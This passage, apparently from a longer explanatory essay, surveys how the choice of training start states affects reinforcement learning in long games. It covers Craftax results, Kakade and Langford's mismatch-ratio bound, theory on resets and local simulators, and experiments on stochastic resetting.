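Craftax is a good place to test these ideas because it combines Minecraft's crafting with NetHack's dungeon and runs very fast. *Craftax* (2024) first rewrites Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft, to run 250 times faster than the original, then adds nine floors with increasingly difficult enemies. The agent earns points the first time it completes each of a long list of achievements, so milestone rewards are built in.

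In the paper that introduced Craftax, neither existing curricula for choosing training levels nor intrinsic rewards made material progress on the game. By late 2025, the best agent averaged only 18 percent of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025).

This is consistent with the gains in mazes, where some levels are far harder than others and a program can choose between them. Every Craftax world has the same nine floors, with the hardest always at the end. Replaying a different world may change where the first trees and caves are, but the agent still has to survive the upper floors before it can practise on the lower ones. A curriculum that began some games on a lower floor, with suitable equipment and a newly generated map, would let the agent practise there from the start.

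Plain training at a larger scale has since achieved far more. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network from scratch, using PPO and a short-term memory. After 20 billion steps, it earned 71 percent of the maximum reward and reached the fire realm on dungeon level 6. The usual benchmark budget is one billion steps, so comparing this result with the 18 percent isn't a fair test of the methods. Measuring what a level curriculum adds would require training with one for the same 20 billion steps and comparing the result with training on random worlds at that scale.

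## What theory says about where training should start

An agent that always starts from the beginning can learn to avoid the states it needs to practise. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two states, i and j. At first the agent spends 80 percent of its time in i and 20 percent in j. It can earn some reward by staying in i, so it learns to stay there, and its share of time in j falls as low as one part in ten million. Progress then stalls because further improvement depends on what the agent does in j.

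To remedy this, they start practice episodes from a more even spread of states. They also proved a limit on how much performance the agent can lose if the designer chooses those states badly.

### The mismatch ratio

The proof covers an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. In each round, a learning routine proposes a policy that picks better actions in the states the agent visits during practice. If the expected gain is large enough, the agent starts following the proposal in a small share of its decisions. Otherwise training stops, and the final policy then satisfies

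η_D(π\*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max over s of [d\*(s) / μ(s)].

- D is the ordinary start distribution, and μ is the one used for practice.
- π is the policy that training produces, and π\* is the best possible policy.
- η_D is a policy's average reward per move from the ordinary start, with later moves counting for less. The left-hand side is therefore how far the agent falls short of perfect play.
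- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1.
- d\*(s) is the share of its time, discounted in the same way, that the best policy spends in state s after an ordinary start.
- μ(s) is the probability that a practice episode begins in s.
- ε is a ceiling on the average advantage per move that any policy could still gain over π, in the states π visits during practice.

The last factor, the mismatch ratio, matters because training makes the missed improvements small only on average over the agent's practice. Suppose the agent misses a gain of 0.5 in a state that makes up 1 percent of its practice. This adds only 0.005 to the training average, so the algorithm may stop without fixing it. If the best policy spends 20 percent of its time in that state, the same mistake adds 0.1 to the average over that policy's time.

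Kakade and Langford also give a sharper version, which divides d\*(s) by the agent's actual share of practice time in s and has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The simpler version needs a second factor because an episode that begins in s may leave it after a single move.

### A game with twenty stages

Suppose a game has 20 stages and the best policy spends a twentieth of its discounted time in each. We treat each stage as a single state to keep the calculation simple. The table gives the mismatch ratio for four ways of choosing where training starts.

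| Practice starts | Chance of starting in a given later stage | Mismatch ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all stages | 5% | 1 |
| Half at the beginning, half spread evenly | 2.5% | 2 |
| 90% at the beginning, 10% spread evenly | 0.5% | 10 |
| All at the beginning | 0 | Infinite |

The second row shows that a designer can keep many ordinary starts while weakening the guarantee only slightly. Kakade and Langford suggest mixing some in because this makes the agent more likely to improve from the ordinary start as well during training. Chen and Xie's agents for Slay the Spire 2 used a half-and-half mixture.

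An infinite ratio means only that the simpler bound guarantees nothing. The sharper version measures the problem for a particular agent. Suppose the agent gets through each stage half the time, and spends as long in each stage it reaches as the best policy does. When it starts from the beginning, it reaches the last stage once in 524,288 games (2¹⁹), and the sharper ratio is also 524,288. With evenly spread starts and γ = 0.99, that ratio can't exceed 100.

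The gap narrows as the agent improves. An agent that gets through each stage 95 percent of the time reaches the last one in 38 percent of its ordinary games, so the ratio falls to about 2.7. This fits the AlphaDefect test, where switching off the practice fights late in training made no clear difference to an agent that already reached the last act in most games.

The bound is much more useful for comparing start distributions than for predicting scores. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies ε by 10,000 even when the mismatch ratio is 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 percent of the largest possible reward, ε would have to be a millionth of that reward, and the proof's upper limit on the number of rounds needed to reach it would be nearly 300 trillion. The proof also doesn't cover PPO, which most of the agents for long games use.

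### Which states does a good player visit?

To make the ratio small, the designer has to know which states the best policy visits, but that is usually part of what the agent is supposed to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an online history of such results, therefore describes the theorem as requiring "an oracle to the optimal state distribution".

Starting from every state with equal probability doesn't require this knowledge, but it gives a weak guarantee in a large game. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the ratio can then be as large as the number of states. If good play in 2048 visits only one in a million of the possible boards, uniform starts give a ratio of at least a million.

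Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of the states that good policies visit. This knowledge can come from recordings of good players or from hand-built states like Choe's 2048 boards. An archive of the agent's own states is a less reliable source, because a weak agent may never have reached the states a good one would visit. The bound does not depend on where the agent loses, so it neither supports nor contradicts restarting from those places, as Chen and Xie did.

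### Practice from positions that never arise

Leaving out states that matter raises the ratio, but adding irrelevant ones hardly does. If half of all training starts are useless and the other half are ideal, the ratio is only 2. In practice, the useless half can do more harm than that suggests.

Suppose the agent makes one decision per game, to attack or defend. Every ordinary game starts from a position in which attacking wins 90 percent of the time and defending wins 50 percent. The designer adds a late-game position that never arises from ordinary play, in which attacking wins 10 percent of the time and defending wins 80 percent. Half of the practice games start from each position.

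A network that can tell the positions apart learns to attack in the first and defend in the second. It wastes half its practice but plays ordinary games as well as before. A network too limited to tell them apart must choose the same action in both. It learns to defend, because defending wins 65 percent of practice games and attacking wins 50 percent. As a result, it wins only 50 percent of ordinary games instead of 90. In this example, the limited network makes the wrong choice whenever more than about 36 percent of practice games start from the late position.

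The theorem accounts for this loss through ε. A policy that could distinguish the positions would raise its win rate by 40 percentage points in half of the practice games, so ε can't be below 0.2. Nothing follows the single decision, so γ is 0 and the other factor is 1. Multiplying 0.2 by the ratio of 2 therefore gives 0.4, which equals the agent's loss. Adding starts can thus lower the ratio while raising the network's remaining error. A similar conflict may have contributed to the Regent agent's decline after it drilled the second final boss in Slay the Spire 2.

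Unreachable starts can even make practice completely uninformative. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove this with a game in which one secret sequence of moves always earns the reward. The agent sees a picture of its situation, but each situation has so many possible pictures that it practically never sees the same one twice. Practice starts are of three kinds:

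- A quarter are on the right path, where completing the secret sequence earns the reward.
- Half are on a failed path, where the reward depends on a coin toss whatever the agent does.
- A quarter are on a decoy path that ordinary play never reaches. There the secret sequence earns nothing, but the same sequence with its last move changed earns the reward.

The secret sequence succeeds in all of the first group, half of the second and none of the third, which adds up to half of all practice episodes. Every other fixed sequence also succeeds in half of them, so the agent learns nothing from comparing sequences. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of the game, even though the mismatch ratio is at most 6 for every policy it may choose. This doesn't contradict the 2002 theorem, which assumes a routine that can find improvements.

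An agent that could return to exactly the same picture and try both last moves could tell the right path from the decoy.

### What returning to visited states makes possible

In ordinary online learning, every episode begins at the normal start. With what theorists call a local simulator, the agent may also return to any state it has already visited and play on from there, as in carousel shaping and Go-Explore. Constructing a state the agent has never visited, as Choe did in the game 2048, requires stronger access than a local simulator provides.

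Two papers from 2021 together prove that returning to visited states can make an otherwise impractical problem manageable. Both assume that the designer knows a list of d features such that the value of every action, under best play, is a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights. They also assume that the best action in every state is better than the rest by a clear margin.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that ordinary online learning can still need exponentially many games. In its example, every move ends the game with probability at least one half. The agent can identify the best action only by happening to choose it from exponentially many or by surviving to the last level. The probability of surviving twenty moves is at most one in a million, much like in the twenty-step chain.

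The same game becomes easy if the agent can reload saved states. Every action except the secret best one and one other has at least a one in six chance of leading to the next level, so an agent that reloads after each failure needs at most six attempts per level on average, or 120 for twenty levels. At the last level, it can keep reloading and trying different actions until it can work out the unknown weights from the rewards.

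Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* that, for any game that meets the two assumptions, the number of moves their algorithm needs grows roughly as d²H⁷, where H is the length of the game, rather than exponentially. The algorithm returns to an earlier state when its estimates for the following move are still too uncertain. The paper compares this ability to revisit states to save files in a video game. The limit on revisits doesn't depend on how accurate the final policy must be, so revisits become a tiny share of the total in long training.

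For a game of a thousand moves, however, H⁷ is 10²¹. The result shows that the two forms of access differ in kind, but it doesn't give a practical way to train an agent. Real games also have no known list of features that meets the first assumption.

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the positive half to much more general value functions, including neural networks. They assume that the learner can represent the correct value function and that there is one spread of states that would give a small mismatch ratio for every policy. The learner doesn't have to know this spread, which removes the main difficulty with the 2002 bound.

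The SimGolf algorithm uses resets to distinguish errors in value estimates from random variation in outcomes. Suppose a move leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 100. A correct value function rates the move at 50, yet it is off by 50 after every try. An incorrect function that rates the move and both later states at 50 appears to have no error. SimGolf returns to the state, repeats the move many times and compares each function's estimate with the average over those tries, so it no longer penalises the correct value function.

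Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that ordinary online learning fails under their assumptions, so the proven separation is still the one from 2021. SimGolf also takes an impractical amount of computation because it searches through all the candidate value functions. A second algorithm, RVFS, avoids that search but needs stronger assumptions. RVFS keeps a list of states to revisit and adds a state when its value estimates for later steps fail a test there. It then retrains the estimates for later steps before those for earlier steps.

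Resets can also make the computation easier. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study exploration in games where a small number of underlying situations produces a huge number of screens. If the agent can return to earlier screens, it can explore efficiently with a routine that learns to predict a number from one screen. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, that routine isn't enough without resets. The agent then needs one that predicts from pairs of screens, which is a harder learning problem.

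But a reset doesn't help every kind of learner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that a learner with a list of candidate policies but no candidate value functions may need exponentially many episodes, even if it can try any action in any state. They also give an algorithm that works with such a list when the agent has both a local simulator and a good spread of starting states, which must cover whatever can follow from any move. Their proof applies to the same kind of game as Rohatgi and Foster's.

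### Going back to the beginning at random

Some researchers use "resetting" for nearly the opposite technique, which interrupts an episode and returns the agent to its ordinary start. This gives the agent no direct access to late states. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) tested this technique by returning the agent to the start with a fixed probability before each move, without erasing what it had learned.

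Resetting an agent to the start can help it find a goal sooner by cutting short its worst attempts. Suppose half of its attempts reach the goal in 40 moves, while the other half wander for 10,000 moves before coming back to the start. The agent then needs 10,040 moves on average to succeed. Resetting it after 50 moves lowers the average to 90, but if it is reset after 30, it never reaches the goal.

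In the first test, the goal was 40 steps from the start on an open 120-by-120 grid, and only the goal gave a reward. The agent kept a table of values but moved at random during training, so its search couldn't improve as it learned. Zhou and colleagues regularly tested the route given by its values, across 2,048 runs for each setting. They also measured how much the same interruptions helped a random walker that learned nothing. Moderate rates of interruption helped both, but sped up the agent's learning more than the random walker's search.

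The extra gain came from how values spread. At first, only the square next to the goal acquires a value, and later visits pass it back towards the start. Interruptions remove many of the long routes, and the shorter ones that remain carry value towards the start in fewer successful episodes. Part of this difference may come from how Zhou and colleagues count episodes, since one successful episode can include several interrupted attempts that the agent also learned from.

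On a 60-by-60 grid, where the agent couldn't wander as far, interruptions slowed both search and learning. In a third grid task, the agent had to avoid a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. High rates of interruption slowed the random walker's search in this task but still sped up learning, so faster search can't fully explain why interruptions help learning.

Zhou and colleagues then trained DQN agents to drive a weak car out of a valley by rocking back and forth to build up speed. They made the valley deeper than usual and tuned the settings beforehand for agents without interruptions. When the only reward was at the top, moderate interruptions helped more agents learn a quick way out, mainly because those agents reached the goal more often. Very frequent interruptions were harmful because the car never had time to build up speed.

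The benefit disappeared when the agent lost a point for every move. It also disappeared in the ordinary, shallower valley, where agents found the goal without help. Zhou and colleagues explain the first result by noting that a penalty on every move gives the agent something to learn from before it reaches the goal. The penalty may also encourage the agent to try new moves, as optimistic initial values did in the game 2048.

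Random interruptions may therefore help with a discovery problem in which the agent wanders off and wastes time. They would worsen a coverage problem in a long game, because they end episodes early, just as fatal mistakes do.
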